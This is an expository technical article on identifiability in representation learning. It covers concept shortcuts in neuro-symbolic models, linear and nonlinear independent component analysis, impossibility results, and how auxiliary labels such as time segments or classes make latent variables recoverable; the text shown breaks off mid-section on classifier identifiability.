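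On parity, the models predicted most labels correctly with mostly wrong concepts. Deep Symbolic Learning, which learns the concepts and a symbolic rule together, probably learned only whether each digit was odd or even. Its accuracy was 20% and its F1 score was 0.07, exactly what a model would get if it used just two of the ten available values, one for odd digits and one for even. Under the best matching of values to digits, such a model would be right on only one odd digit and one even digit.

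In Clevr, the labels provide little reason to learn most of the concepts. Only one of the three class rules involves colour, and only blue and yellow, so the labels don't distinguish a red object from a green one.

Shortcuts do more damage when the test data contain new combinations. In another experiment, Bortolotti and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models on parity but left out every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can fit the remaining pairs by reading odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, then subtracting the second value from the first. This correctly gives 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one and 0 for two digits of the same parity, but it gives −1 for the missing pairs, whose correct label is 1. The table shows label F1 scores with different kinds of extra supervision, where "rule examples" are true concept combinations paired with their labels.

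| Extra supervision | Familiar combinations | Missing combinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule examples | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Without extra supervision, the models were wrong on almost every new pair, far worse than guessing. Rule examples alone didn't help, presumably because they trained the head on true digits, which the encoder wasn't supplying. Concept labels fixed the encoder but gave the head no information about the missing combinations. With both kinds of supervision, the predictions were nearly all correct, although the learned rule scored only 0.69 on the missing combinations and varied widely between runs.

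### Remedies that need no concept labels

Reading each input separately takes little effort and removes many shortcuts, reducing them from 15 to one in the two-digit parity example. But all of Bortolotti and colleagues' models already did this, so their results show the shortcuts that remain. This approach also requires inputs that divide into similar parts, so for Clevr the researchers had to train an object detector to cut out each object first.

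Training on several tasks that use the same concepts can rule out more wrong readings. A second label for whether both digits are 1 rules out the swapped reading, because that reading turns (1,1) into (0,0). Together, the two labels contain the same information as the sum. Tasks that complement each other this well may be hard to find, and identifying continuous latent variables requires different conditions on the tasks.

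Other remedies discourage the encoder from merging concepts. A reconstruction penalty requires a second network to rebuild the image from the concepts and extra variables for style, such as handwriting. Contrastive training trains the encoder to give similar concepts to altered copies of one image and different concepts to different images. In Bortolotti and colleagues' parity experiments, contrastive training made models use more of the available concept values. But neither method improved the concept or rule scores, even when combined with a term that rewards using all values equally often.

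Even if a shared encoder gives every digit its own value, 2 × 5! × 5! = 28,800 ways of assigning values to digits still produce the correct parity under the known rule. A reconstruction network can adapt to any of them by learning, for instance, to draw a 3 whenever the encoder outputs "7". A model that learns its own rule could also compensate for such a renaming, but it can use all ten values without matching them to digits. For example, it could choose among the five values for even digits according to how slanted the writing is.

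### A few labelled examples

Concept labels address the problem directly, but some concepts need many of them. Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, trained an encoder on 70,000 Clevr images and varied the share that had concept labels. With labels for 1% of the images, the encoder identified an object's size with 88% accuracy and its shape with 71%, but its colour with only 22%. With labels for 25%, colour accuracy reached 82%.

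These errors limited which rules a rule-learning program could learn from the predicted concepts. It learned "contains a yellow sphere" when the encoder was trained with 1% of the labels, but it needed about 25% for a rule about a large blue sphere and a small yellow one, and 75% for "a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube".

Andolfi and Giunchiglia use concept labels more efficiently by turning labelled images into prototypes. Their encoder maps each image to a point, and a concept's prototype is the average of the points for its labelled images. The closer a new image's point is to a prototype, the more probable that concept is. Training on the final labels then moves the images' points in a way that depends partly on their distances to the prototypes.

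They tested the method on MNIST-EvenOdd, a version of the addition task that permits shortcuts because its training pairs leave out many combinations. With one labelled image per digit, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 0.04 to 0.96. Pretraining an ordinary encoder on those images and more than 150 altered copies raised it only to 0.55, so the labels alone don't explain the gain. Labelling every 4 and 9 in the training set gave a score of only 0.01. Combining those labels with an entropy term raised it to 0.96, but the same combination reached only 0.31 with another neuro-symbolic method.

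The theoretical argument for prototypes assumes that the encoder already places all images of a concept closest to the same prototype. A label on one image then applies to all of them, so it removes as many shortcuts as labelling every image of that concept. The assumption is plausible for digits but less so for street scenes. On real driving images, Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 images with 21 concepts each, and DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose only from 0.08 to 0.16. On a task with coloured geometric shapes, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled image, and to 0.42 when two had none.

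The method in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) generates concept combinations that fit each label and favours those closest to the prototypes. This simplifies the training because developers don't need to design a new loss function for each task. With one labelled image per digit, the method classified 96% of digits correctly on MNIST-EvenOdd, compared with 27% for a similar search without prototypes.

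On 4 × 4 Sudoku boards labelled only as valid or invalid, accuracy rose from 32% to 99%. Consistently exchanging the four digits never changes whether a board is valid, so at least 4! = 24 readings fit the labels perfectly. The validity labels can help to separate the digits, but not to identify which one is a 3. When a rule treats the values symmetrically like this, labelled examples of the values are necessary to identify them.

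If no one can supply such examples, a model can at least report that its concepts are ambiguous. Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Moose*, note that models which predict each concept independently tend to become confident in one arbitrary reading. One alternative is to train several encoders that learn different readings. If their predictions for a concept differ, the labels may not determine it, and a person can use these differences to choose which examples to label next.

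## What does statistical independence add, and where does it stop?

With discrete concepts, researchers could count every wrong reading that fits the labels. Continuous latent variables allow infinitely many, so recovering them requires further assumptions. The oldest is statistical independence, meaning that the value of one latent variable carries no information about the others. Independence didn't help in the earlier example of three Gaussian variables and one label, because a rotation turned them into three new independent variables. But when the mixing is linear, only Gaussian variables can be rotated into new independent variables in this way.

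### Linear mixing

Linear ICA assumes that x = Az, where A is an unknown invertible matrix. Many papers write x = As, because the field calls latent variables "sources". In the standard example, the sources are the voices of people talking at a party, and each microphone records a different weighted sum of them. The aim is to recover the voices from the recordings without knowing the weights.

If every source has variance 1, the variances and covariances of the recordings are the entries of AAᵀ. Two recordings have two variances and one covariance, but A has four unknown entries, so one quantity, an angle, remains undetermined. For any rotation Q, the matrix AQᵀ and the sources Qz produce the same recordings as A and z. With ten sources, there are 55 variances and covariances for 100 unknown entries, which leaves 45 angles undetermined.

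If the sources are Gaussian, no amount of data can determine these angles, because means and covariances fix a Gaussian distribution completely. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that statisticians had met this problem decades earlier in factor analysis, which also explains data with a few hidden variables.

For other distributions, most ICA methods begin by whitening the data, which means applying a linear transformation that makes the recordings uncorrelated, each with variance 1. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) shows that the whitened recordings are then related to the sources by an orthogonal matrix, so the remaining mixing can only be a rotation or reflection. Whitening uses all the information in the covariances, so a method must use other features of the distribution to find the rotation.

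### How non-Gaussian sources reveal the angle

Suppose there are two independent sources, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Any combination of the whitened recordings with variance 1 has the form

y = cos(t) z₁ + sin(t) z₂

for some angle t. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1 at every angle, so neither reveals t, but its fourth power does. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, excess kurtosis is E[y⁴] − 3, which equals zero for a Gaussian. Expanding the fourth power gives

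E[y⁴] = cos⁴t + sin⁴t + 6 cos²t sin²t.

Since cos²t + sin²t = 1, the number 3 equals 3(cos²t + sin²t)². Subtracting it leaves an excess kurtosis of −2(cos⁴t + sin⁴t).

| Angle t | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | −2 | −1.75 | −1.25 | −1 |

Someone who has only the recordings can calculate the kurtosis in every direction and pick the direction where it is furthest from zero. That direction gives one source, possibly with its sign flipped, and the perpendicular direction gives the other.

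At 45 degrees, the two mixtures are (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. They are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one is zero, the other is √2 or −√2.

Forré proves more generally that if independent sources have variance 1 and the squared weights of a mixture add up to 1, the mixture's excess kurtosis is the sum of the sources' excess kurtoses, each multiplied by the fourth power of that source's weight. The mixture's excess kurtosis therefore cannot be further from zero than that of the most extreme source. This fits the central limit theorem, by which sums of many independent variables tend to look Gaussian.

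Identifiability doesn't depend on kurtosis, though kurtosis is a convenient measure. A variable that is 0 with probability 2/3, and 1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, has an excess kurtosis of zero. A search for extreme kurtosis would fail on mixtures of such variables, but the data still determine the sources because the sources aren't Gaussian.

### The theorem for linear mixing

Pierre Comon published the best-known form of the result in 1994. If the sources are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and A is invertible, then any linear transformation of x with independent outputs recovers the sources up to order, sign and scale.

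The main step is a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. A non-Gaussian source can therefore contribute to only one of the independent outputs. If one source is Gaussian, the others each take up a different output, which leaves one output containing only the Gaussian source. Any other output that included the Gaussian source would be correlated with that one, so the Gaussian source also appears in only one output. If two sources are Gaussian, the data still determine the non-Gaussian sources but can't determine the angle between the two Gaussian ones.

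Independence doesn't determine the order, sign or scale of the sources, because changes in A can compensate for changes in them. For example, doubling a source and halving its column of A leaves every recording the same.

If the recordings also contain Gaussian noise, the sources have to meet a stricter condition, which is that none of them contains an independent Gaussian part. Forré proves that the data then still determine the mixing matrix and the distributions of the sources, up to order, scale and shifts. The noise leaves the value of a source at a given moment uncertain.

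If an encoder has recovered the latent variables up to an unknown linear map, applying linear ICA to its representation can also remove the remaining mixing. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, consider using ICA this way to find concepts inside trained networks, but warn that real concepts are often dependent. Height and weight are correlated, for instance, as are the colours of a bird's wings and head. In one of their examples, a classifier mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern because most of its jack-o'-lantern pictures had dark backgrounds. A method that looks for independent directions is not guaranteed to separate "pumpkin" from "darkness" in such data.

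### Why independence fails for nonlinear mixing

If the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function, independence determines almost nothing. Darmois gave a recipe in 1952 that turns any continuous observations into independent components, whatever produced them. Take people's height x₁ and weight x₂:

1. Replace each person's height with its percentile, y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁).
2. Replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height, y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).
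3. At every height, y₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Knowing someone's height therefore says nothing about y₂, so y₁ and y₂ are independent.
4. The two percentiles together determine the height and weight, so the transformation is invertible and loses no information.

With more observations, the recipe continues in the same way, taking each variable's percentile among cases that match on all the earlier ones.

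The component y₁ depends only on height, even if height is itself a mixture of, say, genetic and dietary factors. Starting with weight gives a different pair of independent components. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that one could also start with any smooth combination of height and weight, so there are infinitely many solutions. Assumptions about each source's distribution don't help, because transforming y₁ and y₂ separately can give each of them any continuous distribution while keeping them independent. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) observes that the recipe works just as well when the true sources are dependent, so finding independent components isn't evidence that the sources were independent.

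Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised this result in 1999 and added a second construction. It starts with two sources that are uniform on a square and rotates every point about the centre, by an angle that depends on the point's distance from the centre and falls to zero before the edge of the square. Each circle of points turns onto itself, so the distribution stays uniform, but the two sources now mix near the centre. Even someone who knew the sources' exact distribution and the mixing function near the edge couldn't determine the mixing function in the middle.

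Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a similar result that became a standard reference in machine learning. It covers any two or more independent latent variables with a density. There are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, while every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. Their proof constructs f in four steps:

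1. Convert each latent variable to its percentile.
2. Convert each percentile to the matching value of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the resulting Gaussian variables with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries.
4. Reverse the first two steps.

For example, suppose z₁ and z₂ are uniform between 0 and 1, and we rotate them by 45 degrees about (0.5, 0.5). The point (0.9, 0.5) moves to about (0.78, 0.78), so changing only z₁ from 0.5 to 0.9 changes both new coordinates equally.

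As with the earlier rotation, f(z) explains the data as well as z does, using a mixing function that undoes f and then applies g. A representation that is disentangled with respect to z is entangled with respect to f(z), and the observations give no basis for choosing between z and f(z). *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that this holds even with infinite data. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found no evidence that the models could reliably learn disentangled representations without supervision.

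The theorem is about arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that rules out the false solutions. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires assumptions about both the model and the data.

### Restricting how the latent variables affect the observation

One way to make the latent variables identifiable is to use side information, such as class labels or time stamps. The alternative is to restrict the mixing functions to a class that excludes the function obtained by undoing f and then applying g. Several proposals restrict the derivatives of g, which describe how the observation changes when the latent variables change slightly.

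A strict version requires g to be a local isometry, meaning that small steps of equal length in latent space must change the observation by equal amounts, whatever their direction or starting point. If x has as many dimensions as z, Hyvärinen and colleagues show that only rotations, reflections and shifts satisfy this, so no nonlinear mixing remains. Conformal maps also allow the amount of stretching to vary from point to point, though not with direction. But in three or more dimensions, by Liouville's theorem, this adds only uniform scaling and inversion, which sends a point at distance r from some centre to a distance proportional to 1/r.

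Images have far more pixels than latent variables, which allows much richer conformal functions. For example, rolling a sheet of paper into a tube bends it through a third dimension without changing any distance along the sheet. Liouville's theorem then no longer limits g. But if two conformal mixing functions fit the same data, the map between their latent spaces is also conformal and keeps the same dimension, so the theorem still limits how the two solutions can differ. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, used this to prove that three or more independent sources, at most one of them Gaussian, are identifiable under conformal mixing up to order, signs, shifts and a common scale.

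Even simple pictures can violate the assumption. Changing a ball's hue affects pixels across its whole area, but moving it slightly affects mainly those at its edge. As the ball grows, the effect of hue grows faster than the effect of position, whereas a conformal map would stretch both equally. Small violations can still allow approximate recovery, which *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) proves for mixing that is almost a local isometry. Conditions on derivatives fit text less well, because words don't change smoothly. Researchers could apply such conditions to a network's numerical representation of text, but would then be making assumptions about the network.

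Gresele and colleagues proposed a looser condition, independent mechanism analysis. It requires the effects of small changes in different latent variables to be perpendicular, but their sizes can differ. They reasoned that people at a party don't choose their positions to suit one another or the microphones, so their effects on the recordings shouldn't line up.

This condition excludes Darmois's solutions. In the two-variable case, x₁ depends only on y₁, while x₂ can depend on both components. A small change in y₁ therefore moves the observation in a direction (a, c), and a small change in y₂ moves it in a direction (0, b). These directions are perpendicular only if bc = 0. Since the map is invertible, b can't be zero, so c must be zero. Each observation then depends on just one component, which means the components weren't mixed.

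The condition still allows other false solutions. Suppose the observations form a round two-dimensional Gaussian cloud. The horizontal and vertical positions of a point are independent, and so are its distance from the centre and its direction. In both coordinate systems, the effects of small changes are perpendicular, so the condition doesn't rule out either one. Buchholz and colleagues regard such cases as exceptional and conjecture that typical sources are identifiable. They prove a weaker result. If the mixing function stays fixed near the edge of the latent space, any gradual deformation elsewhere either breaks the condition or changes the distribution of observations. A separate false solution far from the true one remains possible.

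Perpendicular effects are fairly plausible for images, because two unrelated directions in a space of many thousands of pixels are usually close to perpendicular. But some pairs of concepts change the same pixels in similar ways. For example, enlarging a grey ball on a black background and brightening it both add light near its edge.

Some restrictions on derivatives are too weak to identify the sources. Buchholz and colleagues show that requiring the mixing function to preserve volume still allows false solutions, even when the distribution of the sources is known. They compare such functions to stirring an incompressible fluid, which leaves its volume unchanged.

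Under sparse mixing, each latent variable affects only some of the observations. Suppose x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₂. If we rotate the latent variables by 45 degrees, each observation depends on both, so choosing the model with the fewest connections rules out the rotation. This works even for Gaussian variables. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2025) describes earlier work that proves identifiability from this kind of structure in nonlinear models.

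Leemann and colleagues use an extreme form, in which each concept changes its own set of pixels. The sets can differ between images but must not overlap within one. If an encoder already represents the concepts linearly and ignores all other changes to the image, this condition is enough to recover them up to order and scale, even when they are dependent. It may suit the wings, legs and head of a bird, but not lighting, which affects the whole picture, or a ball's size and hue. In text, topic and tone often affect the same words.

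### Restricting the distribution as well

*Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) lists other families of mixing functions that researchers have studied, including piecewise affine ones. A piecewise affine function divides the latent space into regions and applies a linear map plus a constant shift within each. Many neural networks compute such functions. Kivva and colleagues (2022) assumed both a piecewise affine mixing function and a latent distribution that is a mixture of Gaussians, which resembles several overlapping clusters.

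Suppose two such models fit the same data. Within some small region, the map between their latent spaces is affine, so the two latent densities match there after an affine change of coordinates. A Gaussian mixture's density in any small region determines its density everywhere, so the two distributions match everywhere after the same change of coordinates. If the mixing functions are also continuous and invertible, the whole map between the latent spaces must be affine. This rules out the curved maps that Locatello and colleagues constructed and gives linear identifiability, up to a shift. If the latent variables are also independent and at most one is Gaussian, linear ICA can separate them.

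Clusters are plausible for photographs of distinct kinds of objects, and the developer chooses the decoder's form. But a large enough piecewise affine network can approximate a curved false solution to any accuracy. The true and false solutions may then fit finite data almost equally well, even though only one fits perfectly.

Sparsity in the latent variables can replace statistical independence. A sparse autoencoder, for example, reconstructs a network's activity as a weighted sum of directions, one for each active concept. Squires and Ravikumar restate a classic theorem for this setting. If at most k concepts are active at once, every combination of k concepts can occur, and every set of 2k concept directions is linearly independent, then the data determine the concepts up to order and scale. The last condition is needed to rule out two different explanations of the same activity with k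 concepts each, because subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that sums to zero.

A sentence plausibly involves only a few of the many concepts a language model represents. It is less plausible that every combination of concepts occurs, since some rarely appear apart. Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't enforce the condition on the directions, so the theorem doesn't automatically cover what they find.

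## How can labels make nonlinear independent component analysis work?

Auxiliary-variable ICA requires only that the mixing function be smooth and invertible. The extra information comes from an auxiliary variable u, such as a time segment, the person in a brain scanner, or a class label. The value of u changes the distribution of the latent variables but not the mixing function. As *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) explains, the latent variables then need to be independent only for each fixed value of u, not across the whole dataset.

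Darmois's recipe can turn the data from any one segment into independent components. But one encoder has to do this for every segment, and a false solution that works in one usually fails in another. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1 in the first segment. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2, which are also independent there. If the variance of z₁ rises to 4 in the second segment while that of z₂ stays at 1, the rotated variables have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe requiring independence in every segment as multiplying the number of independence constraints by the number of segments.

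If both variances rose to 4, the rotated variables would still be independent. The segments must therefore differ in particular ways, which the proof specifies.

### A short proof

The simplest version comes from Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*. They divide a time series into segments and assume that the log density of latent variable i in segment τ is

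log p_τ(z_i) = λ_i(τ) q(z_i) − log Z_i(τ).

Here q is a fixed function, λ_i(τ) is a number that changes between segments, and Z_i(τ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call q(z_i) a sufficient statistic. For a Gaussian variable with mean zero and a changing variance σ², q(z) = −z²/2 and λ = 1/σ².

1. Write the log density of x in segment τ. Since z = g⁻¹(x), it equals Σ λ_i(τ) q(z_i) + log |det J(x)| − log Z(τ), where J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of g⁻¹, and Z(τ) is the product of the Z_i(τ). The determinant measures how much the mixing function stretches or compresses the space around x.
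2. Subtract the log density of x in segment 1. The mixing function is the same in both segments, so the Jacobian term cancels. This leaves Σ [λ_i(τ) − λ_i(1)] q(z_i) plus a constant.
3. Suppose a second model, with latent variables ẑ, fits the data equally well. It must give the same differences in log density, so L q(z) = L̂ q̂(ẑ) + constants. The matrix L has a row for each segment and a column for each latent variable, and its entries are the differences λ_i(τ) − λ_i(1). If L has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others, we can solve for q(z) = A q̂(ẑ) + c. The matrix A is invertible because each q(z_i) depends on a different latent variable.
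4. Use linear ICA to remove A. This works because the statistics q(z_i) are not Gaussian. A density of this form requires q to have an upper bound, and a Gaussian variable has none.

The table shows an example with two Gaussian latent variables and three segments.

| Segment | Variance of z₁ | Variance of z₂ | Log density of x, minus that in segment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | −z₁² + constant |
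| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | −z₂² + constant |

Comparing segments therefore reveals z₁² and z₂² without observing z or g. If the two variances were always equal, L would have rank one, and comparing segments would reveal only z₁² + z₂², which stays the same when z is rotated.

The squares don't include the signs, but the signs are also determined. The observations for which z₁ = 0 divide the space of observations in two, and z₁ is positive on one side and negative on the other. Hyvärinen and Morioka warn that recovering the signs this way may be very difficult in practice.

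### Three algorithms

Time-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced with the proof, trains an ordinary classifier to predict which segment each observation came from. The classifier's score for a segment is a weighted sum of the coordinates of its last hidden layer, h(x), plus a constant. With infinite data and segments of equal length, the optimal classifier's score for segment τ minus its score for segment 1 equals the difference in log density from step 2. The hidden layer therefore recovers the statistics q(z_i) up to a linear map, and linear ICA then removes that map.

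In simulations with 20 latent variables, the method recovered these statistics reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures, while the other methods tested did not. Recovery improved with more segments and worsened as the mixing function became more complex. The segment numbers are class labels, and *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to ordinary classification when each class forms a cluster on a sphere that follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution.

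Generalised contrastive learning can use an auxiliary variable u other than segments, such as a class label, a position in an image, or a sound recorded with a video. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, train a network to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs with shuffled values of u. The network's score must have the form Σ ψ_i(h_i(x), u), so each learned coordinate h_i interacts with u separately. At the optimum, the score equals log p(x|u) − log p(x), in which the Jacobian cancels again.

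Their main theorem recovers each latent variable up to order and a one-variable function, without linear ICA or the formula that Hyvärinen and Morioka assumed. It uses the slope and curvature of each latent variable's log density, a total of 2n quantities for n latent variables. There must be 2n + 1 values of u for which the changes in these quantities from one value to each of the others are linearly independent. A sum of one-variable functions has no terms that combine two learned coordinates, so with enough variation in u, the true log densities can match such a sum only if each latent variable depends on a single learned coordinate. The theorem also requires an invertible encoder, though simulations that didn't enforce this worked about as well as time-contrastive learning.

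*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) introduces the identifiable variational autoencoder, or iVAE, which models the data itself. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder estimates a distribution over the latent variables for each observation, and a decoder reconstructs the observation from them. The standard version assumes one fixed distribution for the latent variables, usually a standard Gaussian, so a model with rotated latent variables can fit the data equally well. The iVAE learns a separate distribution for each value of u and assumes that the latent variables are independent given u. The theory allows noisy observations and fewer latent variables than observed ones. It also drops an assumption behind step 4 of the earlier proof, that the statistics are independent across the whole dataset as well as within segments.

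With five latent variables and 40 segments, the iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while three autoencoders that did not use u failed to recover the latent variables. Khemakhem and colleagues also constructed data in which a single observed variable was enough to identify the segment. On these data, time-contrastive learning classified the segments accurately but did not separate the latent variables, while the iVAE still recovered them. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a classifier has learned the log densities the proof relies on.

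### How many label values are enough?

If u can change k statistics in each of n latent variables, the iVAE theorem requires nk + 1 sufficiently different values of u. Comparing nk of these values with the remaining one gives nk equations for the nk unknown statistics. The table applies this to ten Gaussian latent variables.

| What u changes | k | Values of u required | What the theorems guarantee |
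|---|---|---|---|
| Means only | 1 | 11 | Recovery up to a linear map |
| Variances only | 1 | 11 | Recovery up to order and one-variable functions |
| Means and variances | 2 | 21 | Recovery up to order, scale and shift |

If u changes only the means, each class is a cloud of the same shape with a different centre. Suppose every variance is 1, so the clouds are round. Rotating the latent space moves the centres but leaves every cloud round, so the rotated variables are still independent within each class. Adding more classes therefore cannot rule out the rotation.

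If the variances change too, the statistics for each latent variable are z and z². The theorem's linear relation then requires a learned coordinate ẑ and its square each to be a weighted sum of z₁, z₁², z₂, z₂² and so on, plus a constant. The mixture ẑ = z₁ + z₂ is impossible because its square contains 2z₁z₂, which isn't one of these terms. Similarly, ẑ can't include z₁², because its square would then contain z₁⁴. Each learned coordinate must therefore be a rescaled and shifted copy of one latent variable.

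When only the variances change, the smoothness of the mixing function prevents a recovered component ẑ from combining two true components, z₁ and z₂. The relation between recovered and true components then involves only squares, which would allow ẑ² = z₁² + z₂². But √(z₁² + z₂²) has a sharp point at zero, so a smooth mixing function can't produce it.

Having enough values of u doesn't guarantee that they are sufficiently different. If u is a person's age and every λ is a straight-line function of age, L has rank one no matter how many ages the data cover. Khemakhem and colleagues show that the condition holds with probability 1 if the parameters vary randomly and independently.

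If the classes change both means and variances, the theorem can guarantee recovery of at most four latent variables from ten digit classes, and 499 from 1,000 classes. The number of classes it requires is sufficient but not necessary. Sorrenson, Rother and Köthe (2020), in *Disentanglement by Nonlinear ICA with General Incompressible-flow Networks (GIN)*, recovered two latent variables from three classes, although the theorem requires five. The proof probably requires more classes than necessary because it treats z and z² as separate unknowns, even though z determines z².

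Sorrenson and colleagues also trained their network on 240,000 images of handwritten digits and reported 22 meaningful latent variables, including slant and width. The theorem requires 45 classes for 22 variables, and there were only ten, so it doesn't guarantee that these variables are correct, though they may be.

### Do real class labels meet the assumptions?

The class has to explain all of the dependence between the latent variables. For example, men are on average taller and heavier than women, which makes height and weight correlated in a mixed population. But taller men also tend to be heavier than shorter men, so sex isn't a suitable auxiliary variable for separating height from weight. Similarly, wing colour and head colour are dependent within the class "bird" because both vary with the species. Narrower classes can remove some of this dependence, but they leave fewer examples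 in each class.

The label must also affect every latent variable. An object's class may change the typical size and colour in a photograph but have little effect on the lighting or camera angle. Hyvärinen and Morioka show that time-contrastive learning can still recover the variables whose distributions change, if the hidden layer has one coordinate for each of them. Sorrenson and colleagues prove a similar result for Gaussian latent variables without assuming their number is known. In their model, the learned coordinates that don't depend on the class encode everything else, which they call noise.

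But some of this "noise" may be concepts a user cares about. If the class affects neither lighting nor camera angle, the label does not help separate them, and rotations and Darmois's recipe apply to the pair just as they would without labels. If only one latent variable is unaffected, we can still recover it by elimination, because it is the only remaining coordinate independent of the others.

Classes that differ too much cause a different problem. When Sorrenson and colleagues generated classes with too little overlap, their network failed to match the same latent variable across classes and split it into several coordinates. More data helped if the gaps between classes were not too wide. In theory, infinite data would fill the gaps, because Gaussian distributions have nonzero density everywhere. But there may be no real objects halfway between a cat and a truck, in which case more photographs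 would not fill the gap.

The mixing function must not depend on the label. If a sensor helmet sits differently on each person's head, the mixing changes from person to person. Hyvärinen and Morioka had a related problem with brain recordings from nine people. When they trained a classifier to distinguish all segments from all sessions, it learned mainly artificial differences between the sessions. They therefore trained a shared encoder with a separate head for each session, so that each head distinguished only segments from the same session.

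### Labels that come after the latent variables

The proofs apply to labels that come before the latent variables, not to tags that annotators give to finished images. As the earlier example of y = z₁ + z₂ showed, fixing a label that several latent variables cause can make those variables dependent. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner give a more general argument against labels calculated from the observation x. Such a label adds no information to x, so if it could make the latent variables identifiable, x alone would be enough, which contradicts Darmois's result.

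The theorems require the latent variables to be independent within each class, but the label doesn't have to be a cause. A label that depends on only one latent variable preserves this independence. For instance, if hue and size are independent, they remain independent within each class when objects are labeled "red" or "not red". But this label changes only the distribution of hue, so it can't help to separate size from the other latent variables. A label that depends on several latent variables can change all of their distributions, but it usually makes them dependent within each class. Such labels therefore require different theorems, which often combine several tasks.

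### Limits of the iVAE

Even when u is suitable, the iVAE theorem does not cover discrete observations, such as words. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that it did, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their simulations suggest that recovery from discrete observations is possible.

Training can also fail by producing latent variables that depend only on the label, as Kim, Liu and Wei (2022) found in *Covariate-informed Representation Learning to Prevent Posterior Collapse of iVAE*. The encoder receives both x and u, and part of the loss penalises it for departing from the distribution of latent variables that the model assigns to each u. It can avoid this penalty entirely by ignoring x and copying that distribution. They prove that when the observations are noisy enough, such a collapsed model can have a lower loss than one that uses x. To prevent this, they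 combine the encoder with a second one that receives only x and so can't copy a distribution that depends on u. On brain scans of adolescents, the original method collapsed, while the modified one learned variables related to the participants' characteristics.

### Doing without an observed label

In a time series, the auxiliary variable u can be the previous observation. Permutation-contrastive learning uses this choice and trains a network to distinguish real consecutive pairs from randomly matched ones. Independent latent variables are also independent across time, so the current value of z₁ doesn't help predict the previous value of z₂. This adds constraints that unrelated observations don't provide. Hyvärinen and colleagues also describe theorems that cover hidden segments, where an unobserved state switches the distributions and the model has to infer when the switches happen.

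u can also be a second view of the same object or event. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) describes a version in which random perturbations make the views differ. A perfect copy of x would be useless as u because it would add no information.

For unrelated images without labels, a model can try to learn u by clustering. Willetts and Paige (2021), in *I Don't Need u*, compared a clustering autoencoder with an iVAE that received the class labels. They trained each model from different random seeds and measured how well its representations agreed across seeds. They found no statistically significant difference in consistency between the two models. A standard variational autoencoder was slightly less consistent, but they consider the difference unlikely to matter in practice.

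These results concern only statistical identifiability, the agreement between runs. Willetts and Paige point out that what a model learns can also depend on the choice of clusters, since grouping objects by shape, by colour or by both can lead to different representations. They suggest that the network's architecture and training method favour the same clusters in each run, but they offer no theorem and don't dispute the impossibility results. Clusters calculated from x add no information to x, so any guarantee has to come from restrictions on the model. For example, the earlier theorem for Gaussian mixtures needs no observed clusters but restricts the mixing function.

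## When does ordinary classification recover the latent variables?

Researchers designed time-contrastive learning and the iVAE to recover latent variables, but most classifiers are trained only to predict labels. A typical classifier has a nonlinear encoder and a linear head, trained with the cross-entropy loss, which penalises the network for giving the correct class a low probability. If there are enough classes, two such networks with the same predictions have representations that differ only by a linear map. But showing that either network has recovered the true latent variables requires stronger assumptions about how the classes arise.

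### Why two classifiers agree

The head stores a list of weights w_c for each class and gives that class the score w_cᵀf(x). The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. When we compare two classes a and b, the total cancels:

log [p(a|x) / p(b|x)] = (w_a − w_b)ᵀf(x).

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) uses this to compare two networks, (f, w) and (f′, w′), that make the same predictions for every input.

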